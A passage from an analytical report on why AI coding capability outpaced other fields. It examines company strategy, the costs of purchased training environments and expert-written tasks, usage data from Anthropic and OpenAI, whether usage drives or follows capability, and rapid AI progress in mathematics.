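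One possible reason is that coding was less of a priority than Brin's words suggest. The Verge points out that his only formal role was his board seat and that he wrote the 2025 note for a small audience. If Google had moved many of its best people to coding agents then, it would probably have had less need for a strike team a year later.

Anthropic also had a better product to learn from. It previewed Claude Code in the same month as Brin's note, and from then on could watch programmers use an agent to complete whole jobs, a skill that Brin later found lacking at Google. Using its own models internally may also have helped Google less. A model that has learned from public code can do badly on a private codebase, and engineers who find a tool unhelpful will stop using it, so the company stops learning where it fails. But Anthropic had a strong coding model in October 2024, before Claude Code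 was available, so the product can't explain all of its success.

Training methods may also have differed. In 2025 Brin asked for "one recipe and one model" that people could prompt for different uses, and he discouraged separate training where prompting was enough. Google's strike team is apparently developing a model specifically for the company's own code, which suggests that Google no longer considers a general model enough, though it doesn't show what Anthropic did differently.

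The most likely explanation is probably that Google was late to give coding agents its full attention and had no widely used product to show where such agents failed. The evidence is thin, mainly two leaked memos, and someone who wants staff to hurry has a reason to exaggerate how far behind the company is. Still, the case suggests that money and easily checked tasks are not enough to put a company in the lead.

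### Whether the strategy is a story for investors

Companies may talk about automating research because it impresses investors and motivates staff, but their real reason for investing in coding may be that it sells. The timing of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives this view some support. Fortune (2026) noted in June that the company published it while preparing to go public, and an article in the Miami Herald observed that the company's safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar". OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about what businesses can do with its products.

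Some of the evidence doesn't fit this objection. Brin wrote his 2025 note for colleagues, before OpenAI or Anthropic had published any of these figures, and it became public only through a leak. He may have wanted to rouse his staff, but he wasn't addressing investors. Anthropic's public estimate in August was more modest than its private one, whereas a company exaggerating for effect would do the opposite. Anthropic also admitted that it had missed an acceleration in its own research, which isn't flattering. Companies can also be sued over false statements in a prospectus, although it would be hard to prove that a stated ambition was false.

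The aim of automating AI research is therefore probably sincere, but it may not be the main reason these companies invest in coding agents. The agents also bring in a large share of their revenue, and most of the spending that improves them serves both purposes. The two motives would lead to different choices in only a few places. A company that cared mainly about customers would train its models on the programming languages and old systems that businesses use, while one that cared mainly about automating research would train them to design experiments and run its own computing clusters, which few customers need.

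Google looks more like the second kind of company in its work on its private code, and so do OpenAI and Anthropic in the research tasks they use to measure their agents. But none of the three has published how much it spends on such work compared with coding for customers. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through. That breakdown wouldn't have separated coding from other skills anyway.

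## Which fields the purchased training data and environments cover

AI companies buy part of their training material from outside suppliers. These suppliers advertise what they sell, what they pay and whom they want to hire, and their advertisements are the closest thing to a public record of AI companies' investment by field. Their prices are also relevant to how easily models can be trained in each field, because the same sum buys much more practice material in some fields than in others.

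### An environment, a task and a grader

Suppliers usually sell environments and tasks together. The environment is the simulated workplace, and each task adds an instruction and a grader.

Suppose an online shop's code charges tax twice on discounted orders. The supplier packages the project as it was just before its programmers fixed the bug, with the software it needs to run. Two of the project's 300 tests fail because of the bug. The model reads a description of the problem and edits the code, and then the grader runs the tests. The attempt passes only if the two failing tests now succeed and the other 298 still do.

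Barber and Denain's example for office work is a copy of Excel in which the model has to turn raw sales data into a table of revenue by region. The grader compares the model's table with a correct one from the supplier. A model that counts refunds as sales gets the wrong totals and fails.

A coding environment often holds a single task, because setting up another project is cheap. A copy of an office program costs more to build but can hold hundreds of tasks. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, those prices come to about $67 and $1,000 per task, excluding the cost of writing the instructions. The cheap copies may not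 save money, since a researcher at an AI company complained that many are too buggy to be useful.

### What 10,000 tasks cost

Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who worked for environment suppliers and for established and new AI companies. The interviewees said that mathematics and coding were the first fields covered. They described coding as still a major source of demand, while purchases of mathematics tasks may be shrinking and demand for office tasks is growing quickly. Typical office tasks are filing an expense report, updating customer records and making slides from a brief.

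Some of these people sell environments, so they have a reason to predict growth. But Mercor, a large supplier that hires specialists to produce training data, has since acted on the same prediction by buying Deeptune, a company that had spent two years rebuilding hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive describes the purchase in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026).

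Several interviewees agreed that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A few very complex software engineering tasks cost $20,000. An exclusive task costs four or five times as much as one the supplier can also sell to the buyer's rivals.

Barber and Denain compare these prices with an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task. The estimate comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assume that a model makes 64 attempts at a task in each training run, that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and that the company uses the task in five runs:

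500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts × 5 runs = $2,400

For 10,000 tasks, the totals are:

| | At $200 per task | At $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| Compute | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total | $26 million | $44 million |

Tasks that cost ten times as much raise the total by only about 70%. Erdil and colleagues therefore argue that companies should pay for good tasks instead of wasting expensive compute on poor ones. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion. The $2,400 figure was a projection. In August 2025 they put the current figure at about $500 and expected it to rise fivefold within a year as attempts grew longer. They valued compute at the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which is probably well above what a company pays to run its own model.

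A post that jsd quotes approvingly on the AI Alignment Forum gives a much lower range, $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. The number of attempts is similar in both estimates, but the post assumes each attempt costs 10 cents to $1, compared with $7.50 for Erdil and colleagues.

This disagreement matters for comparing fields, because expensive tasks put a field at less of a disadvantage when training uses more compute per task. Suppose a coding task costs $200 and a legal task $2,000. With $2,400 of compute for each, the legal task costs 1.7 times as much to buy and train on as the coding task. With $100 of compute for each, it costs seven times as much.

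### Why coding tasks can be so cheap

Programmers have unintentionally been writing training tasks for decades. On GitHub, someone reports a bug, someone else proposes a code change (a pull request), and the project's owners discuss it and accept or reject it.

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Meta, turned this record into training material. The team copied 4.6 million repositories and collected GitHub activity from January 2015 to August 2024, which yielded 24 million accepted pull requests. Removing automated updates and other unsuitable changes left about 11 million. The team then selected bug fixes that had a linked report. The training run could cover about 51,000 problems, less than half a percent of the 11 million.

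During training, the model read a bug report and the relevant files and wrote a fix. A short program then compared the fix with the one the project had accepted, without running any tests. An identical fix earned 1, a completely different one 0, and an answer in the wrong format −1. This check is crude because a correct fix scores badly if it looks different from the accepted one. Even so, the trained model, built on Meta's Llama 3, solved 41% of SWE-bench Verified, about the same as GPT-4o. To get that score, it wrote 500 candidate fixes per problem and used tests to help choose one, so it was less capable than the percentage suggests.

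SWE-RL is some evidence against the view that coding advanced simply because its answers are easy to check. Wei and colleagues avoided running the tests because of the cost and because most projects don't come ready to run. They had an enormous supply of real problems with known solutions, and a weak check was good enough.

Tasks with a proper test are scarcer, though still cheap. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection that started with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories. A language model worked out how to install each project. A task was kept only if at least one test failed before the repair, every failing test passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, just under 5% of the pull requests. Another method uses a model to plant bugs in working code, which yields many tasks from one project.

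The Chinese company DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At the suppliers' usual prices, that many tasks would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

The most expensive tasks Barber and Denain heard about were in software too. Public code on GitHub made early progress in coding cheap, but public bug fixes don't teach a model to work as programmers do, moving between a code editor, a list of assignments and messages from colleagues who change their minds. Companies now pay a lot for this harder material. Kourabi and Patel even believe that buyers have acquired defunct start-ups for their private code.

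### What a doctor's or lawyer's rubric costs

Medicine and law have no public archive of problems that each come with an approved solution and a test, so someone usually has to write the task. In Mercor's test of professional work, *The AI Productivity Index (APEX)* (2025), rubrics average 36 criteria for medical cases and 28 for legal cases. A medical criterion might require the answer to ask about blood thinners before recommending surgery. The task writer also has to supply the evidence, which averages about 41,000 tokens per medical case.

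Mercor's recruitment page lists hourly pay of $100 to $200 for emergency physicians, $100 for management consultants, $70 to $110 for software engineers, $70 to $80 for finance experts, and $60 to $70 for biologists with doctorates. Sacra's profile of the company, *Mercor*, estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what customers pay.

The time a case takes isn't public, but eight hours of writing and two hours of checking by a second physician seems a reasonable estimate. Those ten hours would cost $1,000 to $2,000 in pay, or about $1,500 to $3,000 with Mercor's share, so 10,000 cases would cost $15 million to $30 million. A legal case that took as long would cost about $1,300 with Mercor's share if the lawyers earned $85 an hour, roughly Mercor's average.

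Hourly pay explains little of the gap between these fields and coding. On Mercor, an emergency physician earns perhaps twice as much as a software engineer, and a finance expert earns slightly less than the engineer. The bigger difference is that a physician spends hours on one case, while a few engineers can write software that extracts 20,000 coding tasks.

Professional tasks also need a realistic setting. Mercor's test of agents in banking, consulting and law has 480 tasks in 33 simulated projects, each with over 160 files on average, according to Epoch AI. Each project supports about 15 tasks, far fewer than an environment that copies Excel can. Real files would be better, but Sacra considers banks and law firms unlikely to give them to AI companies that could automate their business, so Mercor hires their former employees.

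Grading also costs more. If a second model checks each of 36 criteria separately, one medical case with 64 attempts in each of five training runs requires 11,520 judgements. In laboratory biology, grading an attempt may require an experiment. Kourabi and Patel estimate that one experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, grading 64 attempts would cost $32,000.

How easily AI can be trained in a field therefore depends partly on the price of its tasks. Suppose that progress in the earlier model depends on how many tasks a company can afford to buy and train on, with β at 0.5. If legal tasks cost 1.7 times as much as coding tasks, with compute included, the same budget produces about 77% as much progress in law. If they cost seven times as much, it produces 38%. This assumes that an AI system learns as much law from one legal task as it learns programming from one coding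 task, which nobody has measured.

Spending more can't always make up the difference quickly, either. One supplier told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy but managing them and checking their work is hard. Another person worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to do the writing.

### A rough split by field

Suppliers' revenue is large but rarely broken down by field. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Sacra estimates that the company's run-rate revenue, before payments to contractors, reached $3 billion at the end of October. Kourabi and Patel thought in January that Surge AI, an older rival, was earning close to $1 billion a year.

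Catalogues of ready-made tasks give some idea of the mix. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* and Toloka's *Data your model hasn't seen and can't game*, from another data supplier, both publish counts:

| Supplier | Coding | Science and mathematics | Office and professional work | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | 22,000 | No count | 2,620 | 3,558 (web search) |
| Toloka | 2,800 | 4,200 | 3,200 | 650 (mobile apps) |

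The categories overlap, since Toloka's science column includes 2,000 scientific programming tasks and some of its coding tasks involve science or hardware. Mercor advertises more than 50,000 tasks but gives counts for only a little over half. Its professional tasks include 830 in finance, 590 in consulting, 530 in law, 250 in medicine and 40 in accounting.

Task counts can be a misleading guide to spending. If Mercor charged $200 per coding task and $2,000 per professional task, the coding tasks would be worth $4.4 million and the professional tasks $5.2 million, even though there are eight times as many coding tasks. Toloka's 200 or so tasks based on client projects each represent four to eight hours of an analyst's work, so each probably costs much more than a bug-fixing task.

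Hiring data measure paid labour more directly. Mercor's recruitment page lists 912 recent hires across ten roles, of whom 406 (45%) are software engineers and 5% are physicians. Weighting the roles by hourly pay hardly changes the engineers' share. The page shows only some roles at one moment, and other adverts suggest a wider range. For example, the job site DrJobs carries a Mercor advert for shipping and inventory clerks to help a leading AI company.

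Other suppliers name fields without giving amounts. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* lists coding, business software, documents and charts, and expert reasoning. Turing lists coding, science, images and audio, robotics, and a group that includes finance, medicine and law. Prime Intellect, which runs an open collection of environments, has offered bounties for new ones. Barber and Denain found that the bounties covered existing benchmarks, software tools, AI research and textbook questions. An open collection partly reflects what volunteers like to build, so it is weaker evidence of what the big companies want.

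Kourabi and Patel say that coding environments are in the highest demand, though spending on photography, music and design has picked up. They report that Anthropic concentrates on code but has been buying more for computer use and biology. Google mainly buys for coding and computer use, especially machine learning tasks. OpenAI spends the most on data overall because it is pursuing many areas.

Coding is very likely the largest field, and it may account for between a quarter and a half of developers' spending on outside data and environments. That range is based on one supplier's catalogue and another's hiring page, so it could easily be wrong.

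### How poor the evidence is

Estimates of Anthropic's spending differ widely. *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), from the investment firm Wing VC, puts the company's annual spending with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars and projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring spending to $450 million, less than half that amount.

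Both figures could be right, since one describes contracts Anthropic had signed and the other a plan. The plan may also have included environments Anthropic meant to build itself. Wing VC has invested in one supplier of environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). An investor would normally be tempted to make the market look bigger, so the low estimate deserves some weight.

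Spending figures are also hard to interpret because they don't separate environments from other training data. Mercor alone received about $560 million from model developers in six months, but much of that paid for experts' answers and rubrics rather than environments. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that six Chinese companies spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers, but gives no separate figure for environments. Mercor's sales mix may also become less informative about what model developers buy. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, the company expects start-ups and large businesses to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028.

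The largest gap in the purchasing evidence is the work that AI companies do themselves. An investor at Andreessen Horowitz said in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* that all the big AI companies build environments in-house. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees had recently seen substantially more of this. Companies do it to avoid suppliers' margins, to keep their priorities secret, and because they already have the expertise in some fields, such as AI research. Their staff are mostly programmers and researchers, so outside purchases probably understate how much they invest in coding and overstate the share that goes to law or medicine.

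### Whether purchases lead capability or follow it

A company gains little from buying tasks that its model never solves, so the model needs some ability in a field before tasks in that field are useful. Suppliers design tasks with this in mind. Toloka, for example, adjusts its science problems so that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solves each one in 10% to 75% of eight runs. If purchases of legal tasks rose after 2024, one reason may be that models had become good enough at law to learn from them. Purchases and capability would then rise together even if the purchases did not improve the models.

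In coding, the first large gains came before most of the known spending on environments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% of SWE-bench Verified in October 2024, while the Anthropic contracts that Wing VC describes date from 2025. Other, earlier purchases may have contributed. Scale AI, then a leading data supplier, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, but the share that came from coding isn't public.

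Computer use was one of the first fields in which AI companies bought environments on a large scale, even though it was far behind software in early 2025, so they can't have been responding to strong results. Wing VC attributes the early buying to a mix of economic value, detailed records of what the agent did and fairly clean checks. That explanation supports both the demand account and the verifiability account. But computer use was already improving about as fast as software by then, and there is no good evidence yet that the purchases made it improve faster.

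Auriel's *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality* urges task designers to consult labour statistics and choose work that people do and pay for. The title suggests that many designers had been choosing tasks for other reasons.

Training experiments give more direct evidence that purchases can raise capability. Toloka trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, on 1,540 business tasks, mostly in operations and customer support. On a separate test of business automation, the model's overall score rose by 3.4 percentage points, while its scores in operations and support rose by 9.6 and 7.6 points. General improvement wouldn't explain why the gains were largest in the areas that most of the training tasks covered. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) report large gains in professional services from fewer than 1,000 examples.

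Both results come from companies advertising their data, and a leading model may gain less from the same tasks. Surge AI's terms are a little more persuasive as evidence that the data helps, because it lets some AI companies train on a full dataset and pay only if the model improves on the measures they care about. That would be a bad deal for Surge if the data usually made no difference.

In the most likely sequence, general training first gets models to succeed occasionally at tasks in a field. Companies then decide whether to buy practice material, based partly on expected value and the price of tasks, and the material they buy speeds up further progress. Models reached occasional success in coding early, with little help from suppliers, because they had already learned a great deal from public code.

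## Whether heavy use of AI in a field causes progress or follows it

AI companies buy training tasks mainly where models already succeed some of the time, and users similarly give AI the work it can do. A field's share of usage therefore reflects capability as well as demand. Management is one example. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for the June report of its Economic Index, a series about what people use Claude for. Managers were 23% of the respondents, but management tasks were only 4% of Claude sessions, and many respondents named judgement and management as things AI can't do. The 4% may therefore reflect a lack of capability rather than a lack of demand.

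Usage is a better guide to demand when capability stays the same. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Claude's ability to do tax work can't have changed much in that time, so the difference must come from need. Capability also differs between fields and between years, so usage is a weaker guide to demand in those comparisons.

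Frequent use of AI for a task doesn't show that people value that task most, either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study of 207,049 sessions in which researchers used Claude. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. Yet the scientists surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results.

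### What the two companies counted

Anthropic's Economic Index uses a language model to match a sample of Claude conversations to tasks in the occupational database O\*NET. A February 2026 sample covered one million conversations on the Claude.ai chat service and the API, through which other software uses Claude. Coding was the largest use at 35%, according to The Decoder. In its March report on that sample, Anthropic (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai traffic, down from 24% in November, while coding continued to move to the API.

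The June report replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling and added a classifier that identifies what each conversation produces. Computer and mathematical work still made up about 30% of usage, compared with 4% of American employment. But only about a sixth of conversations in the chat service and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, produced code or other technical work.

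OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers only personal accounts and excludes users who were under 18 or had opted out of training. It sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and used a model to classify one message from each. Advice, information and writing made up nearly 80% of messages, and computer programming 4.2%.

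### Why coding's share ranges from 4% to 36%

Some of the gap comes from differences in how tasks are categorized. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic usage data shows economic divide* (2025) compares all computer and mathematical tasks, which were 36% of Claude's usage and under 8% of ChatGPT's. That is more than a fourfold difference, but about half the difference calculated from the 4.2% figure.

Personal use explains only part of why technical help is less common in ChatGPT's data than in Anthropic's. By June 2025, 73% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, whereas the early Anthropic data that Chatterji and colleagues use for comparison covers only conversations that might involve a job. But even among ChatGPT's work messages, technical help of every kind, including mathematics and data analysis, made up only a little over 10% in July 2025.

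Claude also has different users. About 30% of the people in Anthropic's survey work in computing or mathematics. Even within Claude's data, the share of coding depends on who has adopted the product. In September 2025, Anthropic found that coding made up a larger share of use in countries where few people used Claude, and that uses were more varied in countries where many did.

The companies also divide work differently among their products. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to around 5% in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers were moving to the API and to coding agents. Total messages grew more than fivefold that year, so the number of technical messages roughly doubled. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues the series to September 2026 but still excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, and OpenAI warns that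 it probably understates technical work.

The choice of unit, such as users or tokens, can matter more than any of these. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex with ChatGPT in June 2026. Fewer than 1% of active personal users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but it produced 16.5% of the tokens that personal users received from the two products. On business accounts, 17.3% of users had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. The average business user of Codex therefore got about ten times as many tokens from it as the average business user got from ChatGPT.

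The results depend just as much on how usage is averaged. At the companies where Johnston and colleagues had good data on job titles, Codex accounted for 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens but 88.3% of all engineers' tokens combined, because a minority used it very heavily.

People can cite the 63% to argue that coding dominates demand, though some Codex work isn't coding, or cite the 4% to argue the opposite. Token counts are a closer measure of commercial demand, because many businesses pay by the token, but they give more weight to long jobs. According to Anthropic's June report, a conversation that builds an app uses more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, and an explanation uses about a fifth as many. These differences may not match how much users value the work, since a lawyer could value a short explanation more than a programmer values an app.

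### Usage and the features of tasks

In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) studied which features of a task attract AI use. They took the usage shares of about 3,500 O\*NET tasks from an early release of the Economic Index and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score each task from 1 to 10 on 35 features, such as how repetitive it is and how much it depends on other people's feelings. For each feature, they then calculated how closely the tasks' ranking by score matched their ranking by usage.

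Creative, complex tasks with little routine got the most use, but the relationships are weak. The strongest correlation, for coming up with ideas, is 0.173, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation in rank. Usage is also uneven, with 5% of tasks accounting for 59% of it. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the tasks into three groups and found that the average "dynamic problem solving" task got about a third more use than the average procedural one, mostly because of a few very popular tasks.

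The study concludes that people hand over the hardest early stages of mental work to Claude. That may be right, but the data would look similar if models happened to be good at software and software tasks scored high on complexity. The study doesn't measure how well Claude does each task or what anyone would pay for it. It also doesn't adjust for how many people do each task, so a common task can get more use than a rare one that AI does better.

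A study like this can show where people use AI and help predict where they will use it next, but it can't show whether usage causes progress, because it covers a single period. A regression with all 35 features would have the same problem. The sample also seems to contain only tasks that people had brought to Claude, since the lowest usage share is above zero. It therefore leaves out tasks that AI can't do at all, which would be the most informative about the effect of capability.

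None of the features measures how easily someone can check the result. The closest feature, how predictable the outcome is, has a correlation of −0.135 with usage. This is poor evidence against the verifiability account, because a new program can be hard to predict and still easy to test. Agarwal and colleagues recommend following usage over time and comparing it with measured capability.

### Whether usage rises before or after a release

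If heavy use caused progress, usage should be high before a new capability appears. For each of three advances, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) gives the date when a leading company released the first widely available system and the date when people began to use such systems widely at work.

| Advance | Release | Wide use at work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
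| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 4 months |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| Agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 8 months |

Heavy use partly has to follow progress, because nobody can use a product before it exists. Images are a better test, since ChatGPT users could already make them before the product improved. Images and other media made up 2% of messages in July 2024. Their share jumped in April 2025, after OpenAI had released new image-generation features, and was still above 7% that summer. Heavy use can't have prompted those features, because few messages involved images before the release. The effect of the next release is less clear. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports a rise to 7.8% after a new image model came out in April 2026, but the share had been growing since the start of the year and ended up barely higher than in summer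 2025.

Users also ask for harder work as models improve. In a small sample of personal Codex accounts, Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of users who requested at least one job that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. Better models probably explain much of the increase, along with practice and a changing mix of users, since people's need for day-long jobs surely didn't grow twelvefold in five months.

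The same pattern appears across occupations. Dominski and colleagues had three language models rate, on a 100-point scale, how much of each occupation's work AI could do at each stage of AI development. Across 141 occupations, the rise in this score correlates at 0.71 to 0.77 with the share of workers who use generative AI, depending on which stages are compared. The score for AI before chatbots does not correlate with usage. But the raters were recent models probably trained on text about where people use AI, so their ratings may partly reflect usage.

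Usage can also change for reasons unrelated to capability. At OpenAI, some late-adopting departments, such as legal and recruiting, increased Codex's share of their tokens from about 20% in early April 2026 to 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions. Among business customers, the number of legal users of Codex grew 108-fold from February, compared with fivefold for engineers, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. That growth mostly reflects how few lawyers had been using Codex, and the average legal user outside OpenAI still got only 1.9% of their tokens from it.

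Better models may even reduce a task's share of usage. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that debugging fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, possibly in part because newer models left fewer bugs to fix. The decline does not show that programmers' demand for working code fell.

These dates are fairly good evidence that usage follows capability, but they don't rule out that demand caused the capability to improve. Many people may have wanted good pictures in 2024 but not requested any because the results were bad, and OpenAI may have improved the feature because it expected these people to use a better version.

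### Whether usage predicts later gains

Heavy use today might still speed up progress next year, through revenue or users' reactions. The obvious check is whether the most used fields are the most capable a year later, but they will be even if usage has no effect. In these four invented fields, usage is half of current capability, plus or minus 5 for accidents such as a popular app or a cautious employer:

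| Invented field | Capability now | Usage now | Capability next year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60 | 35 | 75 | 15 |
| Q | 60 | 25 | 65 | 5 |
| R | 20 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| S | 20 | 5 | 35 | 15 |

The correlation between usage now and capability next year is 0.87. It arises because capable fields attract users and remain capable. To remove this effect, a researcher can estimate:

capability next year = a + b × capability now + c × usage now

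Here c is the effect of usage among fields where AI is equally capable today. P and Q start level, and P, which has more users, gains 10 points more than Q. R and S also start level, but R, which has more users, gains 10 points less than S. The two differences cancel out, so c is zero.

This test depends on a good measure of current capability. If the benchmark is so easy that all four fields get full marks this year, holding the score fixed makes no difference, and each extra unit of usage appears to add 1.6 points of capability next year. This is a real risk for coding, where models have reached the top of one benchmark after another. The test can also mislead if two fields have the same score today but models are easier to train in one of them, because users may choose the field that is improving faster. Including each field's gains over the previous few years would reduce this bias.

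No public dataset seems to pair usage with measured capability, field by field, over several years. The ratings by Dominski and colleagues allow only a crude test. From reasoning models to agents, the score for the work of software developers, 79% of whom used AI, rose about 11 points, while the score for a group of office support workers, 44% of whom used it, rose 19. If heavy use caused progress, the developers' score should have risen more. However, the usage surveys came after the first agents, and the developers' score had less room to rise because it was already high. A proper test would run old and new models on the same tasks in each field and compare the gains with usage in the year before.

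### Demand before language models

Wages from before language models existed are one possible instrument for demand. Dominski and colleagues publish employment and hourly wages from 2019 for the ten occupations whose scores rose most and the ten whose scores rose least. Multiplying these by 2,000 hours a year gives a rough wage bill for each occupation:

| Occupation | Wage bill, 2019 | Rise in AI score |
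|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $187 billion | 57 |
| Maids and housekeepers | $34 billion | 11 |
| Computer programmers | $33 billion | 65 |
| Proofreaders | $0.3 billion | 59 |

Employers spent about as much on housekeepers as on programmers, and about 700 times as much on software developers as on proofreaders. Neither comparison fits the idea that AI advances most where the wage bill is largest. Only the second is a fair test of a language model, because software development and proofreading both involve working with text, while housekeeping is physical work.

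Wages understate the demand for proofreading, however, because nearly everyone who writes at work also corrects text. In the ChatGPT study, writing was about 40% of work messages, and about two thirds of all writing messages asked for changes to text the user had supplied. A better measure would add up the wages paid for the time spent on a task across all occupations. Models also learned to correct text through general training, so companies didn't have to invest in proofreading specifically to improve it.

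These occupations come from the two ends of the list, so they are useful for illustration but not for estimating a relationship. A full test would cover all occupations with mostly digital work and use measured performance instead of ratings. Past spending on software could also serve as a measure of demand, but it has a similar weakness, because businesses bought the most software for work that was already digital and orderly, which probably also made it easier to train AI to do that work.

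### How a small lead can grow

Usage may both follow capability and increase it. Suppose coding is ahead of law by some number of doublings in time horizon. Each doubling of the lead brings u doublings of extra usage, and each doubling of extra usage adds g doublings to coding's lead over the next year. Law also recovers a fraction r of the gap each year, through transfer or because the easy gains in coding run out. Then:

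next year's lead = (1 + u × g − r) × this year's lead

If u = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the lead grows by 30% a year. If coding starts half a doubling ahead of law, its time horizon is 41% longer. Five years later, coding is 1.86 doublings ahead, and its time horizon is about 3.6 times as long as law's. If g is only 0.1, the lead shrinks by 10% a year, and coding's time horizon is about 23% longer than law's after five years. A small lead becomes a large one only if u × g is greater than r.

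There is good evidence that u is well above zero, but hardly any about g. Cursor's gains from its users' reactions were small, and businesses keep most of their data out of training, so a large g would probably have to come from revenue. Because 79% of software developers already use AI, the number of users can't keep multiplying, and further growth has to come mainly from heavier use by each developer.

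If the loop between use and progress is strong, coding's original lead could have come from anything, including the large supply of public code or one company's early decision to focus on it. By the fifth year, coding would have the most users, the most revenue and the fastest progress, and data from that year wouldn't show which came first. The early years are more informative. Models made their first large gains in coding before coding products had many users or much revenue, so usage may have widened coding's lead but probably didn't create it.

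## Mathematics: fast progress with little commercial demand

In coding, customers, revenue and capability grew together, and each may have helped the others. The role of demand is easier to judge in mathematics because few customers pay for proofs. Students and engineers use AI for homework and calculations, but they rarely need a new theorem. Between November 2025 and March 2026, investors valued two start-ups in mathematical AI, Harmonic and Axiom Math, at about $1.5 billion each. Neither had any revenue, according to *Robinhood CEO’s math-focused AI startup Harmonic valued at $1.45 billion* and Sacra's *Axiom Math*.

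AI companies are helping to pay the people who read their models' proofs, which suppliers don't usually have to do when customers are eager to buy a product. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a charity that funds research, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are its partners, and the money will support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI's own collection already listed 719 mathematical manuscripts.

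If customers' payments decided which skills advance, mathematics should have fallen far behind coding, but it kept up.

### From the Olympiad to research problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad asks the world's best school pupils to solve six problems with proofs. Harmonic's model Aristotle solved five of the six problems from 2025, a gold-medal standard, the company reports in *Announcing Our Series C Funding As We Build Momentum Towards Mathematical Superintelligence*. Aristotle wrote its solutions in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same standard that summer with proofs in ordinary prose, which people had to mark.

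FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, goes well beyond school mathematics. Research mathematicians wrote the problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, and each has a definite answer that a program can check. When the tier came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. It also solved the last problem that no other model had solved, as reported by henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

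The odds of a correct answer thus rose from about 1 to 19 to about 40 to 1, an increase of several hundredfold in 14 months. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds that a client would accept an agent's project rose about 27-fold in 13 months. The comparison is rough, because odds rise faster on a test whose questions are all about equally hard, and the revision of Tier 4 may have removed some faulty problems. Even so, these distortions would have to be very large for progress in mathematics to have been slow.

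### How OpenAI and Anthropic's Alpöge settled two famous problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven Millennium Prize Problems. Only one had been solved before September 2026, and AI then helped to settle two more within three months.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), OpenAI found that it can by running 10,000 agents on an unreleased model for about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it.

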